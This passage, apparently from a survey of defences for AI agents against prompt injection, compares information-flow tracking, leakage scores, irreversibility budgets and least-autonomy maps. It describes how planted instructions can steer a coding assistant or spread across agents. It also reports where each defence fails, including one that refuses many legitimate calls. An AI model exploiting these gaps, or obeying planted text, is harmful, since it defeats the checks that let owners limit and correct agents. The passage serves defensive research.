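In tests with five models, ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of ordinary tasks. These results depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but with naive descriptions it blocked only 27.3%, and half of the ordinary tasks failed.

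ChainCaps has two weaknesses that matter especially for a coding assistant. It can lose track of data when an agent writes a script to run later or passes data between shell commands, which coding assistants do routinely. It also can't determine which part of the model's context influenced an answer, so it applies the strictest limits in the context to everything the model writes afterwards. Reading `payments` once would block every later write to `site` in that session. Clearing these limits between tasks reduced wrongful blocks from 45% to 20% in difficult cases.

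### How much a defence leaves open

Counting successful attacks shows only what happened when an agent tried something. Ajar, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built on AgentDojo, also presents a defence with calls that the agent never made. For the rent task, these include changing a different payment, entering the wrong amount and reading another file. If U is the set of calls that the task doesn't need, the defence's *leakage* is

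Σ<sub>c ∈ U, allowed</sub> w(c) / Σ<sub>c ∈ U</sub> w(c),

or in words, the share of unneeded calls that it would allow, weighted by harm. The weight w(c) runs from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people.

The table compares five defences that use Claude Sonnet 5 to make their decisions. Permission Assistant uses a model to judge each call, and AC4A enforces a policy that a model writes for the task. The first two rows are reference points that use the benchmark's own solutions.

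| | Leakage | Attacks it would permit | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tools the task needs | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not tested |
| Only the tools and arguments the task needs | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | Not tested |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
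| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |

An agent with only the tools its task needs could therefore still carry out 99 of the 609 attacks. Restricting the tools' arguments as well removed almost all of these attacks, but nobody has a solution for Task 3 to copy the arguments from.

Permission Assistant, CaMeL, Progent and AC4A differ too little in leakage to be ranked on it, but they differ widely in how much work they let the agent finish. CaMeL limited leakage partly by refusing 41.5% of the calls that should have been allowed, compared with 8.8% for Permission Assistant.

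Auto mode leaked clearly more. It is designed to block destructive actions and those aimed outside the user's environment, so it is less likely to block an unneeded read. Its score also covers only the calls its agent did not refuse, and the researchers had to request those calls through the system prompt, which is not how the product normally works.

### Actions that nobody can undo

An agent can do permanent damage with a permission that expires after a minute. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that change nothing, actions that can be exactly reversed, actions that can only be compensated for at some loss, and actions with no remedy. The coding assistant changes nothing when it reads an issue, and it can restore a setting it has changed. Cancelling an order may still incur a fee, and nobody can take back private code that strangers have copied. A better planner can't reduce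 the damage from a mistake once the action is complete.

Small losses can also add up across agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) describes a company with 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company will accept at most $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure in a day. If a price alert makes every agent buy at once, the total exceeds the company's daily limit even though each order is within its agent's limit.

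Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose one budget for all of the company's agents, whereas a delegation budget follows a single chain. Before an action e, trusted software estimates c(e), the loss likely to remain after refunds and other recovery. It allows the action only if

reserved + committed + c(e) ≤ B,

or in words, if the charges for pending and completed actions, plus the new charge, stay within the budget B. In the simulation, the charge is 52% of an order's price. A $15,000 order therefore costs $7,800 of the budget, and $250,000 covers 32 such orders.

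With only separate limits, the 50 agents exceeded the company's tolerance by a factor of 2.4 on average, and 1,000 agents by a factor of 48. The shared budget kept every run within the tolerance when the charges were correct, but it admitted only 14% of the orders in the rush.

Wrong charges made the budget unreliable. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs when attackers passed off nonrefundable payments as refundable, and in 59% when the event that triggered the buying also reduced refunds. These figures all come from simulations, but records of real test runs do suggest that agents act together. A single planted instruction produced the same kind of action in an average of 84% of the agents that encountered it.

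The method is harder to apply to the coding assistant. Purchases can be measured in money, but there is no agreed price for leaking `payments`, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that data loss may need its own budget. If a single leak would be unacceptable, the budget has to block the action or send it for approval, as an ordinary ban would.

### Minimising autonomy as well as permissions

An agent can also cause harm through other agents, even if each has only the permissions its job needs. Suppose the assistant has no access to the company's live website, but a deployment agent installs whatever it finds in `site`. Planted text could make the assistant write a harmful change there, which the deployment agent would then release.

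*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that owners should minimise an agent's autonomy as well as its permissions. Autonomy here means how far an agent's influence reaches, not how much work it can do unattended. The paper links agent U to agent V if a score for the pair reaches a threshold θ and either U can write something that V reads or the two can communicate directly. An agent's effective autonomy includes everything it can do itself and everything that can be done by the agents it can influence, directly or through others.

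The score is higher when the resources are further apart in the organisation. Two resources that have only the company in common score 1/2, and two in the same department score 1/8. The score can double if the resources are sensitive. An owner can use the resulting map to find links that need an approval step or narrower permissions, such as the one from the assistant to the deployment agent.

The map shows possible influence, and Parisel says a link is not evidence that data flows along it or that one agent would obey another. The results also depend on θ, which the owner chooses. A low value may flag almost every pair of agents, and a high one may hide a dangerous link. The score measures distance and sensitivity but not what an operation does, so reading a repository and deleting it are zero distance apart. Parisel illustrates the method with a worked example, which can't show whether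 the method would find real problems without too many false alarms.

Removing links also reduces how much work can be done unattended. The deployment agent has to read the assistant's fix before the repaired `site` can go live, so the owner can add a review between them, but cutting the connection would mean giving up automatic deployment.
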